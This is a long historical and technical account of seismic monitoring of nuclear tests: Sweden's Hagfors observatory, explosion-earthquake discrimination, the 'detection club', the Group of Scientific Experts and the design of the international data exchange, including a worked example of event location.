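Israelson tested how well the observatory could identify explosions from their P-waves alone. Comparing mb with Ms was the most reliable method at Hagfors too, but small events often produced no visible surface wave. He used digital records of 32 presumed explosions, 17 of them in eastern Kazakhstan, and of 177 earthquakes across Eurasia. The American agency's bulletins did not list 40 of these events, which the observatory had located with help from Nordic and Canadian stations.

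Two of his measurements worked well together. Complexity compares the motion later in the record with the motion in the first few seconds, so a short, sharp pulse has a low value. The other is the third moment of frequency:

TMF = ∫ f³ S(f) df / ∫ S(f) df

S(f) is the strength of the signal at frequency f. Because the formula cubes the frequency, a signal with more rapid oscillations has a much higher TMF.

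An explosion in Kazakhstan on 29 December 1969 had a complexity of 5.1 and a TMF of 21. An earthquake of almost the same magnitude in Central Asia that September had a complexity of 5.8 and a TMF of 12. The TMF separates these two events much better than complexity does. Together, the two measurements completely separated explosions from shallow earthquakes at Hagfors magnitudes of 5.5 and above.

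Complexity and TMF were less reliable for smaller events and for other places. The one Chinese explosion had a complexity of 8.3 and a TMF of 13, which put it among the earthquakes. Explosions near the Urals produced long, ringing records with complexities mostly above 10. Earthquakes more than 100 kilometres deep looked like explosions.

Israelson then described each P-wave with twenty numbers, ten for how the motion was spread over the first ten seconds and ten for its frequencies. A computer used them to sort the events into two groups of earthquakes (shallow and deep) and three groups of explosions (in Kazakhstan, near the Urals and near the Caspian Sea). It identified about 90 per cent of the explosions correctly and mistook a few per cent of the earthquakes for explosions.

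Those rates are probably too favourable, because Israelson used the same events to set up the sorting rules and to test them. When he tried the rules on separate events, the computer recognised a smaller share of the explosions, although he warned that there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. Even a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would produce about 225 false alarms a year, because there are roughly 7,500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above annually. Israelson recommended his method as a supplement to the mb–Ms comparison, which FOA also worked on extending through negative evidence.

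*Definition and identification of seismic events in the USSR in 1971* treats a whole year as a trial run for monitoring a complete test ban. It covers 180 earthquakes and 19 explosions in the Soviet Union, using signals measured at Hagfors and records from the Yellowknife array in Canada. It also compares American estimates of the events' depth with those from an institute in Moscow.

### The aftershocks at Novaya Zemlya

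On 27 October 1973 the Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen bomb of about four megatons under the southern part of Novaya Zemlya. Its magnitude was 6.9, close to the 7.0 expected from the relation between yield and magnitude for the islands. Ten small events followed within four hours. Under a test ban, other governments would have wanted to know whether any of these was a second, smaller explosion.

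In *Aftershocks caused by the Novya Zemlya explosion on October 27, 1973*, a paper in *Nature*, FOA's researchers located the events from the arrival times of P-waves and S-waves at Nordic and North American stations. They used the Hagfors records to determine what kind of events these were. None had produced a detectable surface wave, which on its own would have made them look more like explosions than earthquakes. But their signals were complex, while the explosion had produced a simple pulse, so they seemed to come from a different type of source.

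Seismologists knew that underground tests can cause two kinds of aftershock. A large explosion melts and vaporises rock, leaving a cavity that causes small shocks nearby as it breaks up, beginning soon after the test. An explosion can also set off generally weaker earthquakes more than ten kilometres away, sometimes months later. The FOA researchers concluded that the ten events came from the cavity, though they had seen no sign that it had collapsed completely.

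The link to the explosion is secure because the area has very few earthquakes. Hellesen (2019) counts 57 in a standard catalogue for 1960 to 2016, about one a year. He also reports that nobody had previously observed aftershocks from a test at Novaya Zemlya.

Few other short-period recordings of these aftershocks survive, so Hellesen and his colleagues scanned the paper rolls from Hagfors and converted the traces into digital signals. The largest aftershock had a magnitude of 4.8. The P-waves were clear but the S-waves were weak, which seismologists now often take as a sign of an explosion. They compared the recordings with those of a magnitude 4.7 earthquake on the same islands in 2010. Its S-waves were also weak at Hagfors, although the ARCES array in northern Norway recorded them clearly. Weak S-waves from Novaya Zemlya are therefore poor evidence of an explosion if Hagfors is the only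 station that recorded them.

### Counting other countries' tests

All five nuclear powers of the 1980s were secretive about their tests to some degree, and none published exact yields. *Nuclear explosions*, a chapter by Fieldhouse and Norris in the SIPRI yearbook for 1987, describes their policies. The United States announced most tests but deliberately left out some small ones, and usually gave the yield only as below 20 kilotons or as 20 to 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union generally announced only some of its explosions for civilian purposes. France no longer announced its tests, but seismologists in New Zealand usually reported them. China neither confirmed nor denied its tests. Britain tested jointly with the United States in Nevada, and the two governments apparently reported all of those tests afterwards. Some governments ran detection networks for their intelligence services and usually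 kept the results to themselves.

FOA published lists of known and presumed explosions, which Fieldhouse and Norris call the most regular and complete available from any government. FOA compared its own data with those of other observatories and revised the lists as new information came in.

The observatory also announced individual tests quickly. In July 1985, Swedish military scientists reported that the Soviet Union had set off a fairly weak underground explosion the night before, near Mezen on the White Sea. In *Sweden Reports Soviet A-Blast Near White Sea*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times, an official at Hagfors compared the signals with those from explosions near the Caspian Sea that had made caverns for storing gas. He believed this was another civilian project, probably to divert a river, and recalled a blast of similar strength in the same area in May 1981.

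The location and strength were measured, but the purpose was a guess because seismic signals do not show what an explosion was for. Bergkvist and Ferm note that the Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions to survey for minerals.

FOA also published an annual count of nuclear tests by country. In February 1987 it reported 21 tests for 1986, the lowest number since 1960. The United States had carried out 12, France eight and Britain one. *Twenty-one nuclear tests in 1986* (1987), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, lists totals of 30 for 1985 and 55 for 1984. FOA attributed most of the fall to the Soviet Union's voluntary moratorium on testing, which began in August 1985.

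The count was useful because the moratorium was politically contested. The Soviet government wanted the United States to join it, and a public list with no Soviet tests for 1986 supported the Soviet claim to have stopped. Neither superpower had produced the list, and foreign seismologists could check it against their own records. This check was especially important because Sweden, though officially neutral, had secret military ties with the West. Governments without detection networks could also use the figures in Geneva without relying on an American or Soviet announcement.

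In *Monitoring Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1977), Israelson and his FOA colleague Ola Dahlman explained how nuclear explosions produce seismic waves and how seismologists detect, locate and identify the explosions. The book also covered station networks, international data exchange and ways a state might try to hide a test, and it listed estimated yields for explosions from 1963 to 1976. A delegate could use it to follow both the politics of a test ban and the measurements.

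FOA and SIPRI merged their records. Bergkvist and Ferm published the combined list in 2000, based mainly on FOA's data, with additions from files that the nuclear powers had since declassified. It contains 1,032 American explosions, 715 Soviet, 210 French, 45 British, 45 Chinese, three Indian and two Pakistani. Bergkvist and Ferm warned that some entries could still be wrong.

### What the Swedes missed

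On 11 July 1985, in the same month as the White Sea announcement, weak signals came from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The United States attributed them to a nuclear explosion of less than one kiloton, based on data from the new NORESS array in Norway. Hagfors did not report an explosion, reportedly because of computer trouble.

The following April the Soviet Union said that it had carried out nine nuclear explosions in 1985, more than seismologists had agreed on. FOA's figures from February 1987 list 30 explosions in 1985, of which 23 were American, French or British. That leaves at most seven for the Soviet Union, two fewer than it had declared.

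FOA's preliminary count for 1986 was probably low as well. Fieldhouse and Norris list 23 tests for that year, including 14 American ones, where FOA counted 12. FOA's totals are best read as minimums. Likewise, the absence of Soviet tests from its list during the moratorium makes large secret explosions very unlikely but does not rule out very small ones.

Hagfors was poorly placed to record French tests. Mururoa, the Pacific atoll where France did most of its testing, is about 15,000 kilometres away, far beyond the distance at which P-waves carry well. FOA combined its own data with those of other observatories, although The Press credited its figures to Hagfors alone. Monitoring in Sweden also could not detect radioactive leaks from the French site, but Swedish scientists examined material collected in the southern Pacific.

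A single station also could not reliably measure an explosion's size. For the 17 Kazakh explosions in Israelson's study, the Hagfors magnitudes averaged almost 0.4 higher than those of the US Coast and Geodetic Survey. Under the yield relation for Kazakhstan, that difference makes a bomb look about three times as powerful as it was. Averaging over many stations reduces such errors but requires data from other countries.

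### Hagfors today

Hagfors is now an auxiliary station of the International Monitoring System (IMS), the test-ban treaty's worldwide network, so it sends recordings to the data centre in Vienna on request. The present array dates from 2001, when FOI chose ten new sites for the seismometers and renovated the main building.

In 2021, after that equipment wore out, FOI replaced the seismometers and the digitizers, which turn the ground motion into data, but kept the fibre-optic cables. The new digitizers' file systems soon became corrupt, for reasons nobody has established, and the station lost data six times. On four occasions a GPS receiver failed and the station lost accurate time. Seismologists need exact arrival times to locate an event. Olsson and colleagues report no major hardware failures since July 2024.

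One person did Sweden's analysis of these recordings in 2020, but by August 2025 the team had grown to five scientists. The team has also begun to measure infrasound, sound too low for people to hear, which can reveal explosions in the air. In *New Infrasound Monitoring Capabilities in Sweden*, Grumer, Ivandic and colleagues describe early tests on three quarry blasts within half an hour on 19 November 2024, between 10 and 80 kilometres from the array.

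## From the "detection club" to the Group of Scientific Experts

When Myrdal presented her count of the world's seismic stations in August 1962, Sweden and seven other governments had already submitted a plan for using them. In a joint memorandum of 16 April 1962, these eight members of the Geneva disarmament conference, which belonged to neither alliance, suggested monitoring a test ban with existing national observation posts and adding new ones where the parties agreed. An international commission of a few highly qualified experts, possibly from non-aligned countries, would process the data and report on any suspicious event. The parties would have to give the commission the facts it needed to explain an event, and they could invite it to visit the site.

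The wording on visits was vague enough to support both sides' positions. The Soviet government could argue that invitations were voluntary, and Western governments could argue that the duty to supply facts included a duty to invite. The commission would also have been hard for the superpowers to accept, because a handful of scientists, possibly from small countries, would have told the world whether the United States or the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. When the Group of Scientific Experts first met in 1976, the plan still relied on existing stations, but the group's members had no authority to make such a judgment.

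### The detection club

Sweden took the first step away from the commission in 1965. On 2 September it submitted a memorandum, reprinted in the United Nations' *Report of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament* (1965), on what its scientific advisers called a "detection club". The Swedes discussed only detection, leaving aside identification and inspection. They argued that a good station could detect an explosion of about one kiloton from up to 10,000 kilometres away. That is a quarter of the way round the Earth, so such a station covers half the globe, and no country is large enough to keep the signals inside its borders. But few countries, if any, could monitor the whole world from their own territory, so the others would need their neighbours' data.

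Members of the club would continuously exchange short bulletins of measurements and send copies of the full records on request. The Swedes suggested sending the bulletins over a telecommunications network like the one the World Meteorological Organization used for weather data. Selected stations in a fairly small number of countries would supply the data, using common standards for instruments and formats, and any scientist could use the data. Some stations would deliberately stay outside the club so that a government planning a secret test would be less sure how small the explosion had to be to escape notice.

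The club would supply data "for independent analysis", so each country would draw its own conclusions. The Swedes wrote that they wanted to spare scientists an unwanted political burden. Sweden also had a practical interest, because it was planning what became the Hagfors observatory and expected to receive other countries' data in return for its own.

Britain replied a week later with a report on its research. British scientists had found that seismic arrays worked well at distances beyond 3,000 kilometres, whereas the stations planned in 1958 had a range of 1,000 kilometres, so fairly few arrays would be needed. But the British still expected some events of magnitude 4 and above to remain unidentified without on-site inspection. They wanted the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain to examine recent advances together, which would have excluded the countries that most needed the detection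 club.

The Swedish foreign ministry then invited scientists to Stockholm for May 1966. The Press' *Swedish Disarmament Bid* (1966), a Reuters report from that April, lists their countries as Japan, India, Australia, Canada and possibly Italy. The ministry described its aims far more boldly than the advisers had, saying its main goal was a "perfect system of detection" that every country would accept and that would make inspections unnecessary.

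### Moscow's conditions

Sweden also asked Poland whether it would take part, and planned to invite Romania and the United Arab Republic. The Polish government turned to Moscow for advice, and the question went up to the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party. On 26 April 1966 the Politburo approved secret instructions for Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet representative in Geneva. The CPSU Politburo's *Directive, CPSU CC Politburo to Cde. Roshchin, Soviet Representative in Geneva* (1966) told him to say that the club deserved attention if it could lead to a treaty banning underground tests. It also set three conditions:

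- States would supply seismic data only as a matter of good will.
- Joining the club would not oblige them to accept international inspection or monitoring on their territory.
- Each state would evaluate the data for itself, and no international body would do so.

*Extract from Decisions of the Politburo of the CPSU CC* (1966), from a party record completed on 4 May, presents the same conditions in the form of advice to the Poles. Moscow approved of Poland going to Stockholm, mainly to learn in detail how the club would work.

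The third condition ruled out the commission of 1962, but the Swedish club needed almost no change to meet all three. Roshchin was even instructed to tell the Swedes that Moscow had noticed their reliance on national means of detection. The main possible difficulty was a remark in the Swedish memorandum that an international body might have to coordinate the flow of data. Because the instructions were secret, they are better evidence of what the Soviet leaders wanted than Soviet speeches in Geneva. But they contain no offer of Soviet data, and ten years later Sweden was still trying to organise the exchange.

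### A calculation that could not settle the argument

Meanwhile, Sweden tried to show by calculation that a test ban was verifiable. Myrdal presented the findings in June 1967, and the American representative, William Foster, responded with a list of questions. The Swedish diplomat Axel Edelstam answered them on 20 July, with Ulf Ericsson of FOA in his delegation. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifteenth Meeting* (1967), the Swedes had calculated that a monitoring system would mistake only one earthquake for an explosion in fifteen years. They also found that a British method based on the complexity of signals recorded far away could reduce the inspections needed to one every two years.

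These results depended on how much deterrence a treaty needed. The Swedes considered a level of 10 per cent sufficient, presumably meaning a one-in-ten chance of catching a violator, and said that American scientists had used the same figure. Edelstam explained that the system had to discourage cheating, not provide intelligence. He conceded that other investigators might choose different political requirements and get different results. A government that wanted a nine-in-ten chance of catching a violator could accept Sweden's seismology and still reject its conclusion.

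Six years later, on 10 July 1973, the Geneva conference held another meeting with experts. Console, who took part, lists seven papers, most of them on national research. The Japanese compared earthquakes and explosions recorded at their Matsushiro observatory. The Americans described a research programme and commented on an earlier Japanese paper about magnitudes. The Swedes reviewed their recent work, and the Italians discussed the prospects for cooperation.

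Dahlman and Israelson, who attended for Sweden, concluded that occasional meetings of this kind would never produce concrete results. They wanted one group of experts to work continuously under the conference, with a clear mandate from governments and a consistent agenda. This account comes from later members of the Group, but the list of papers makes the reasoning easy to follow. To build a network, scientists have to agree on stations, data formats and procedures and then test them together, which they don't have to do at a meeting where each delegation only presents its own results. When experts met again in April 1976, the Iranian delegation complained that they had found no improvement in the threshold for seismic verification since 1973.

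### The Swedish proposal of 1976

Sweden laid the groundwork with two working papers dated 26 March 1976. One, CCD/482, outlined a worldwide network of about 50 highly sensitive stations that would regularly send evaluated data to an international data centre. The Swedish delegation claimed that such a system could detect, locate and identify most earthquakes and explosions equivalent to about one kiloton. It said the technical obstacles to verifying a complete ban seemed to be gone.

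Britain disagreed. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1976), British experts put the threshold of existing networks at between 3 and 50 kilotons, even if the tester did nothing to hide the explosion. They thought that the "area of darkness" below a body-wave magnitude of about 4.5, where seismologists could not identify events, might in some circumstances conceal a 50-kiloton test. By the yield relations that the National Research Council later published, an explosion of that magnitude would ordinarily yield about 1.2 kilotons in eastern Kazakhstan and 4 in Nevada, so the 50-kiloton figure described conditions unusually favourable to a cheat.

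Sixteen experts from eight countries, none of them from the Soviet Union, discussed these questions in Geneva from 20 to 22 April. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1976) shows that on the last day Gustaf Hamilton of Sweden formally proposed a group of governmental experts on "international co-operative measures to detect and identify seismic events". He read out draft terms of reference, which Sweden circulated as working paper CCD/495, and asked the members to consider them before the summer session.

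Britain supported the proposal at once, although its ambassador had just told the conference that national seismic means could never adequately verify a complete ban. He thought international cooperation could still improve the identification of events above magnitude 4.5. Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States also agreed to the proposal, though several of the Western governments doubted Sweden's view of verification. The Soviet Union and its allies spoke well of that view but at first took no part in setting up the Group.

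### The decision of 22 July 1976

After long consultations and some changes suggested by Canada, the conference established the Group on 22 July. Its mandate was to specify an international monitoring system, including:

1. a global network of seismic stations, chosen from those that existed or that governments had already planned;
2. the data that the stations would have to supply;
3. the means of sending the data quickly between stations and data centres;
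4. the facilities, procedures and finances of the centres;
5. the cost of the whole system.

Console condenses this list to stations, communications and data centres. The experts were also to estimate how well the system would detect and identify seismic events.

The conference kept most of the Swedish draft, including the statement that the Group's responsibility would be "purely scientific". Hamilton's draft had asked the Group to define what the system could do, without saying how. The July text added that the Group could use data from "experimental exercises involving the whole or part of the specified global network". This addition allowed the experts to organise trials under their original mandate, without asking the conference for permission to go beyond a paper study.

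The July text also provided that the Group would meet informally, with unofficial working papers, and submit formal reports to the conference. The Group was to seek consensus in those reports. Where the experts could not agree, each could include his own view, but a lone objector had no right to suppress the others' findings.

The Group would also elect its own chairman and could keep the same one for as long as it liked. Three weeks earlier, the same conference had set up a working group on environmental warfare and required it to change its chairman at every meeting, as the conference itself did.

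### Who sat in the Group

Any member of the Geneva conference could nominate experts. Other UN members could do so if the conference invited them, and five asked for invitations in time for the first session: Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Norway. Norway had already contributed a paper on telling earthquakes from explosions, and the British ambassador had singled it out as a country of considerable seismological importance. An invitation gave a small state with a good seismic array a way to contribute to negotiations at a conference it did not belong to.

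The first session, from 2 to 6 August 1976, brought together experts or representatives from these five countries and 12 of the conference's 30 active members. Romania was the only Warsaw Pact country represented. In the following weeks, Sweden asked the absent members to reconsider, and the Netherlands appealed to the socialist states in particular.

The Soviet Union joined within a year. Console lists 21 members of the conference that attended at least one of the first four sessions, the last of which ended in August 1977. They include the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Mongolia and Poland. New Zealand had also accepted an invitation by then. Soviet policy on verification had meanwhile become more flexible. In the autumn of 1976 the Soviet government indicated to the UN General Assembly that it was willing to discuss ways of checking the circumstances of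 a seismic event on site. Inga Thorsson, who led the Swedish delegation, welcomed this change in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Twenty-Ninth Meeting* (1977). The change may have been connected to the Soviet decision to join. By March 1978 the Soviet experts included Pasechnik, who had worked with Ericsson on the SIPRI study ten years earlier.

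At its first session the Group elected Ericsson as chairman, and he served until his death in November 1982. On 10 February 1983 it unanimously elected Dahlman, another Swede from the same institute. He served until 1996, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Ola Dahlman*. Both chairmen came from a neutral state, but the scientific secretary for all twenty years, Frode Ringdal, came from Norway, a NATO member. Ringdal directed the NORSAR institute from 1977. The United States had paid for the institute's first array, Norway's main instrument, to study how to verify a test ban, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna's *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*.

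The conference renewed the Group's mandate several times. The first mandate covered five sessions and ended with a full report in March 1978. The second lasted for three more, until July 1979. The third began in February 1980, and the Group took nine sessions to produce its report in 1984. After that the Group continued to meet about twice a year, and it had held 39 sessions by August 1994.

This gave Dahlman and Israelson the continuity they had found missing in 1973. Console names six participants in the 1973 meeting. Four of them, including Dahlman and Console himself, also attended the Group's last meeting in August 1996. Between sessions the experts held workshops in their home countries, starting in 1978 with a workshop in Tokyo and a visit to the Matsushiro observatory. Donald Springer, an American member, invited them all to a reception at his hotel once a session.

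### What the limits bought, and what they cost

The mandate forbade the Group to assess whether its system could adequately verify a complete ban. Sweden had put this limit into its own draft, and the United States insisted on it, arguing that such judgements belonged to governments. Without the limit, American seismologists might have signed a report declaring a ban verifiable while American policy still required on-site inspection. Under the decision, a government did not endorse the system by nominating experts to study it.

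The same limit met Moscow's 1966 condition that each state evaluate the data for itself. The close match suggests that this brought the Soviet experts to Geneva, but that is an inference. The condition outlasted the Cold War. Ringdal and his co-authors note that the 1996 treaty also leaves the assessment of possible violations to member states.

The drawback was that the Group could never answer the question the governments were arguing about. If it found that a network could identify explosions down to a certain magnitude, Sweden could call that sufficient and Britain could call it useless, as they had in April 1976. Nigeria had asked the conference to connect the Group's work more directly with a test ban, and publicly regretted that the decision ignored its suggestions.

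Because the Group was restricted to seismology, it stayed out of the old quarrel over on-site inspection, and neither superpower had to concede anything by sending a seismologist. Hamilton's draft had referred to "seismological and other relevant data" at the data centres, but the final text omitted those words. The Group therefore had no mandate to design networks for detecting radioactive debris or sounds in the air and the ocean, though a complete ban would have to cover those environments too. It also had no say on nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. The Americans considered these a serious obstacle, because a country could learn something about weapons even by firing a bomb of a well-known design to dig a canal.

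The plan to use only existing and planned stations was cheap, and it spared the superpowers the foreign control posts they had argued about in 1958. But it left gaps in the network wherever nobody had built a good station, and it revived the West's 1958 objection to relying on a suspected country's own stations. More stations abroad could provide a check on large events, but perhaps only nearby stations could detect the smallest explosions.

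Governments gave the Group's reports more weight than papers by independent scientists because they had chosen the experts themselves. The experts also had employers at home, and a member might defend his government's position on a sensitive point. The consensus rule protected the superpowers from being outvoted, but it meant that the reports required much patient drafting.

The bluntest critics thought the technical work itself was a mistake. East Germany said technical talks were of little use until all the nuclear powers were ready for a treaty, and warned that they could create an illusion of progress. Mexico said that the expert meetings and the new Group "only thickened the smokescreen" hiding some nuclear states' lack of political will. Sweden replied that the Group's slow work was no reason to put off political negotiations. In February 1977, Thorsson announced a Swedish draft treaty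 that provided for an exchange of seismic data.

The critics were right that seismologists could not supply the missing political will, and the conference did not negotiate the treaty until 1994. But the Group may not have caused any of the delay. In 1976 the Soviet Union was refusing to sign a ban unless all the other nuclear powers did, and the United States still wanted inspections. Neither position depended on the seismologists' work. Japan suggested that, in the meantime, the Group's results might at least help to lower the 150-kiloton limit that the superpowers had set for themselves in 1974.

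## How the data exchange was designed to work

In March 1978, less than two years after its creation, the Group gave the Geneva disarmament conference its design for a monitoring system. *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977), a confidential account by a Canadian delegate, records that the experts had agreed on first drafts of the remaining chapters by August 1977.

NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary* (1978) describes a system in which more than fifty observatories would report what they recorded, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) would carry the reports over its weather network, and international data centres would combine them into lists of located events. The experts worked out four example networks rather than choosing the stations, since the choice depended on what governments would offer. Each network had 50 stations with short-period instruments,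 which suit P-waves, and 50 with long-period instruments, which suit surface waves. Many sites had both types.

### What a station reported

The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts (1979) included a sample telegram about a large South Pacific earthquake in the technical appendices to its second report. The P-wave took 13 minutes and 21 seconds to reach an array 94 degrees away, or about 10,400 kilometres. An analyst at the station coded the first movement on the record as IPCU 1919020. I means the analyst could read the time to within 0.2 seconds, and P is the type of wave. C and U mean the ground first moved up on the short-period and long-period instruments respectively, and the digits give the time, 19:19:02.0.

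The next entry, M1X19035 T3A60, describes the strongest movement in the first six seconds. It came at 19:19:03.5, had a period of 3 seconds, and moved the ground by 60 nanometres, or 60 millionths of a millimetre.

Short measurements of this kind are Level I data. The full list has 52 numbered items, though for most events a station would send only a few readings of the P-wave. A complete Level I report contained:

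- the arrival time of the P-wave, the direction of the first movement, and a code for how clearly the analyst could read it;
- the strongest P-wave movement in each of four intervals (0–6, 6–12, 12–18 and 18–300 seconds after the first arrival), with its time and period;
- the strength and period of the background noise just before the signal;
- later arrivals, especially reflections from the surface above the source, which help to show its depth;
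- the arrival and strength of S-waves;
- the largest surface-wave movement, and the movement at periods near 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds;
- from arrays, the direction of the source and an estimate of its location, origin time and magnitude;
- the analyst's remarks.

Several of these items are more useful for discrimination than for finding the event. The four intervals show roughly how complex the signal was, and FOA's method of negative evidence needs the long-period noise. The suggested remarks include "quarry blast" and "rock burst", but none for a suspected nuclear explosion.

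In the early trials, as Console describes them, analysts read the seismograms by eye every day, and each country's national data centre put the readings into a standard format. The station's daily bulletin sheet followed a Soviet model.

### Over the weather lines

The national centre numbered its messages in sequence from the start of each year. The sample telegram is number 2351 of 1978, the first of a batch of eight covering 24 hours. The centre also had to report when a station stopped operating and when it restarted. Recipients could therefore tell if a message was missing or a station had been out of operation.

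In 1965 Sweden had suggested using a network like the WMO's. The WMO network already existed, and in many remote places it was the only practical way to send data quickly. Seismologists were already using it with their own telegraphic code, to which the Group added about 30 identifiers. The network's other users had to agree to any change, and the WMO approved regular Level I traffic only from 1 December 1983, as the Group reported to the Conference on Disarmament (1984).

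To find out whether the lines had enough capacity, the Group asked the WMO to study the kind of busy day that would occur only a few times a year. Each station with short-period instruments would report 50 earthquakes. A station with both kinds of instrument would send 50 messages of 300 characters each, or 15,000 characters. The study included 57 such stations and 38 with only one kind of instrument. Together they would send 1,159,000 characters, or a little over one megabyte at one byte per character.

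The WMO took Moscow and Washington, two main hubs of its network, as the sites of the data centres. It expected difficulties on lines that ran at only 50 or 75 baud. At 50 baud, a telegraph line carries about 400 characters a minute, so the messages from one fully equipped station would take up about 37 minutes on a line that was also needed for weather reports.

### Matching the arrivals and finding the source

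On that busy day the data centre would receive reports of 3,800 P-wave signals from 76 short-period stations. Data from one station can't show which of its signals came from the same event as a signal recorded in another country, so the centre has to match them. This is difficult because the centre needs an event's location to decide which signals belong to it, but has to calculate that location from the same signals.

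Seismologists use trial and error to work out which signals came from the same event. A computer takes a few arrivals, finds a place and time that could explain them, and predicts when the wave should have reached other stations. If those stations reported signals at about the right times, it adds them to the event and calculates a better location. If not, it tries another combination. Seismometer arrays speed this up because they give the direction and rough distance to the source.

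The calculation looks for the location and origin time that make the following sum as small as possible:

S = Σ (tᵢ − t₀ − Tᵢ)²

Here tᵢ is the arrival time that station i reported, t₀ is the origin time, and Tᵢ is the wave's predicted travel time from the trial location to that station. Each bracket is the difference between the reported and predicted arrival times.

A hypothetical example on flat ground shows one round of the calculation. Four stations lie 800 kilometres east, west, north and south of the first trial location, and the wave travels at 8 kilometres a second. If the event happened there at noon, the wave should reach all four stations 100 seconds later. The table gives the times in seconds after noon.

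| Station | Predicted arrival | Reported arrival | Mismatch | Mismatch after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 100.0 | 97.1 | −2.9 | −0.1 |
| West | 100.0 | 107.1 | +7.1 | −0.1 |
| North | 100.0 | 98.4 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| South | 100.0 | 105.9 | +5.9 | −0.1 |

The wave arrived in the east 10 seconds before it arrived in the west, so the event must have been east of the trial location. Moving the location one kilometre east shortens the eastern path by a kilometre and lengthens the western one by the same amount, which accounts for a quarter of a second of the difference. To account for all 10 seconds, the location has to move 40 kilometres east. The 7.5-second difference between north and south likewise moves it 30 kilometres north. The four mismatches average 2.1 seconds, so the event happened about 2.1 seconds after noon.

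With these corrections, S falls from 96 to about 0.04. The remaining mismatches are equal, so a second round only has to move the origin time back by a tenth of a second. Suppose a fifth station, 1,640 kilometres from the corrected location, reported signals at 207.4 and 236.0 seconds. The centre would expect the wave there at 207.0 seconds, so it would assign the first signal to this event and keep the second for another event.

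A real centre has to account for the Earth's curvature, use tables of travel times instead of a single speed, and find the event's depth. Its accuracy depends on how well the tables match the rock the waves pass through. If the wave travelled 2.5 per cent faster to the northern station, it would arrive more than two seconds early, and the calculation would put the event too far north. The Group therefore wanted regional travel times as well as global averages.

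Once the centre had located an event from P-waves, it would search the reports for surface waves that fitted the same location and time. It would calculate the magnitudes and send a bulletin to all participating states. Each government would then decide for itself whether the event had been a nuclear explosion.

### Waveforms on request

A government suspicious of an event in the bulletin might want to see the recorded waveforms, which the Group called Level II data. Under the 1978 design, its national centre would request them through an international data centre. Access was narrower than in the Swedish detection club of 1965, where any scientist could have used the data.

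One reason for sending waveforms only on request was their size. An instrument that takes 20 readings a second produces 12,000 numbers in ten minutes. At five characters per number, that record would take two and a half hours to send over a 50-baud line, whereas a 200-character Level I message would take half a minute. The 1979 appendices therefore included details of an international express mail service. Magnetic tapes posted in Brasília on a Monday evening reached Edinburgh on Thursday morning. But neither Sweden nor any Warsaw Pact country belonged to the service at the time.

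The other reason was political. An editorial in *Nature* of 6 April 1978, which NORSAR reprinted, praised the Soviet Union for eventually cooperating fully in the Group, which France and China had stayed away from, and for letting the Group use five Soviet stations in its calculations. But it said those stations could not be expected to supply data routinely before there was a treaty, because the Soviet Union would see this as close to giving away state secrets. Waveforms were more revealing than Level I reports, since foreign seismologists could measure them again and look for things the station's own analyst had left out.

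By 1984 the argument about size was weakening. The Group told the Conference on Disarmament that, according to some national studies, modern telecommunications could carry digital waveforms quickly and in practically any quantity requested. Other studies had found that waveforms gave better estimates of an event's location and depth. In a report that all its members accepted, the Group nevertheless kept the rule that states would send waveforms only on request. It also said it could not estimate the number of requests until it had tried the whole system.

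### The Soviet proposal and the linked centres

On 15 August 1986 the Soviet Union itself proposed an exchange of Level II data in conference paper CD/724. The title presented the exchange as a way to verify that states were not conducting nuclear tests. The Soviet moratorium on testing, by then a year old, may have made the offer easier, since recent records from Soviet stations would contain no Soviet tests for foreigners to study. The offer still removed an important political obstacle to making waveforms part of the regular exchange.

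The Group set out a revised design in its fifth report, CD/903, in March 1989. One of its main ideas was a system of several linked international data centres. Console dates this idea to 1987 and places the centres in Washington, Moscow, Stockholm and Canberra. The 1978 design had also provided for more than one centre, but the new system was to connect them by fast links that could carry waveforms as well as Level I data.

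With four centres, neither superpower would have to rely on a list of events that only the other had compiled. Sweden was neutral, and Australia, though an American ally, was far from Europe and close to the thinly covered southern oceans. But four groups of analysts could turn the same data into four different bulletins, which they would then have to reconcile. After trying the arrangement, the Group moved to a single centre.

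The change from Level I reports to waveforms greatly increased the volume of data. According to Console, the telex lines of the 1970s carried 80 bits a second. In 1991, when the participants exchanged waveforms by satellite, the flow was 3.1 megabytes a day, which one such telex line would have taken three and a half days to send. The flow is now 36 gigabytes a day, nearly 12,000 times as much, and one telex line would take about 114 years to send a day's data.

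### Where the design could fail

Most good stations were in the northern hemisphere. The *Nature* editorial estimated that seismologists could detect explosions of one or two kilotons in hard rock across most of it, but made no such claim for the southern hemisphere. Six years after the first report, the Group found the situation essentially unchanged and asked for better stations in Africa and South America. It also hoped for instruments on the seabed, because land stations cannot fill the gaps in the oceans.

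A gap in the network also makes other mistakes harder to notice. Suppose the analyst at the northern station in the example reads the arrival two seconds late. With all four stations, the calculated location moves 8 kilometres south, and mismatches of about half a second remain at every station, a sign that something is wrong. Without the southern station, the error doubles to about 16 kilometres and the mismatches disappear, because three arrival times can always be made to fit when there are only three unknowns: east-west position, north-south position, and origin time.

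Weak signals emerge gradually from the noise, so analysts were likely to read them late and might choose different starting points. The Group's code had a separate mark for arrivals that were uncertain by more than a second. At the distance in the sample telegram, one second corresponds to about 23 kilometres on the ground. An analyst could also introduce an error by forgetting that a common type of short-period instrument delayed the signal by about 0.3 seconds.

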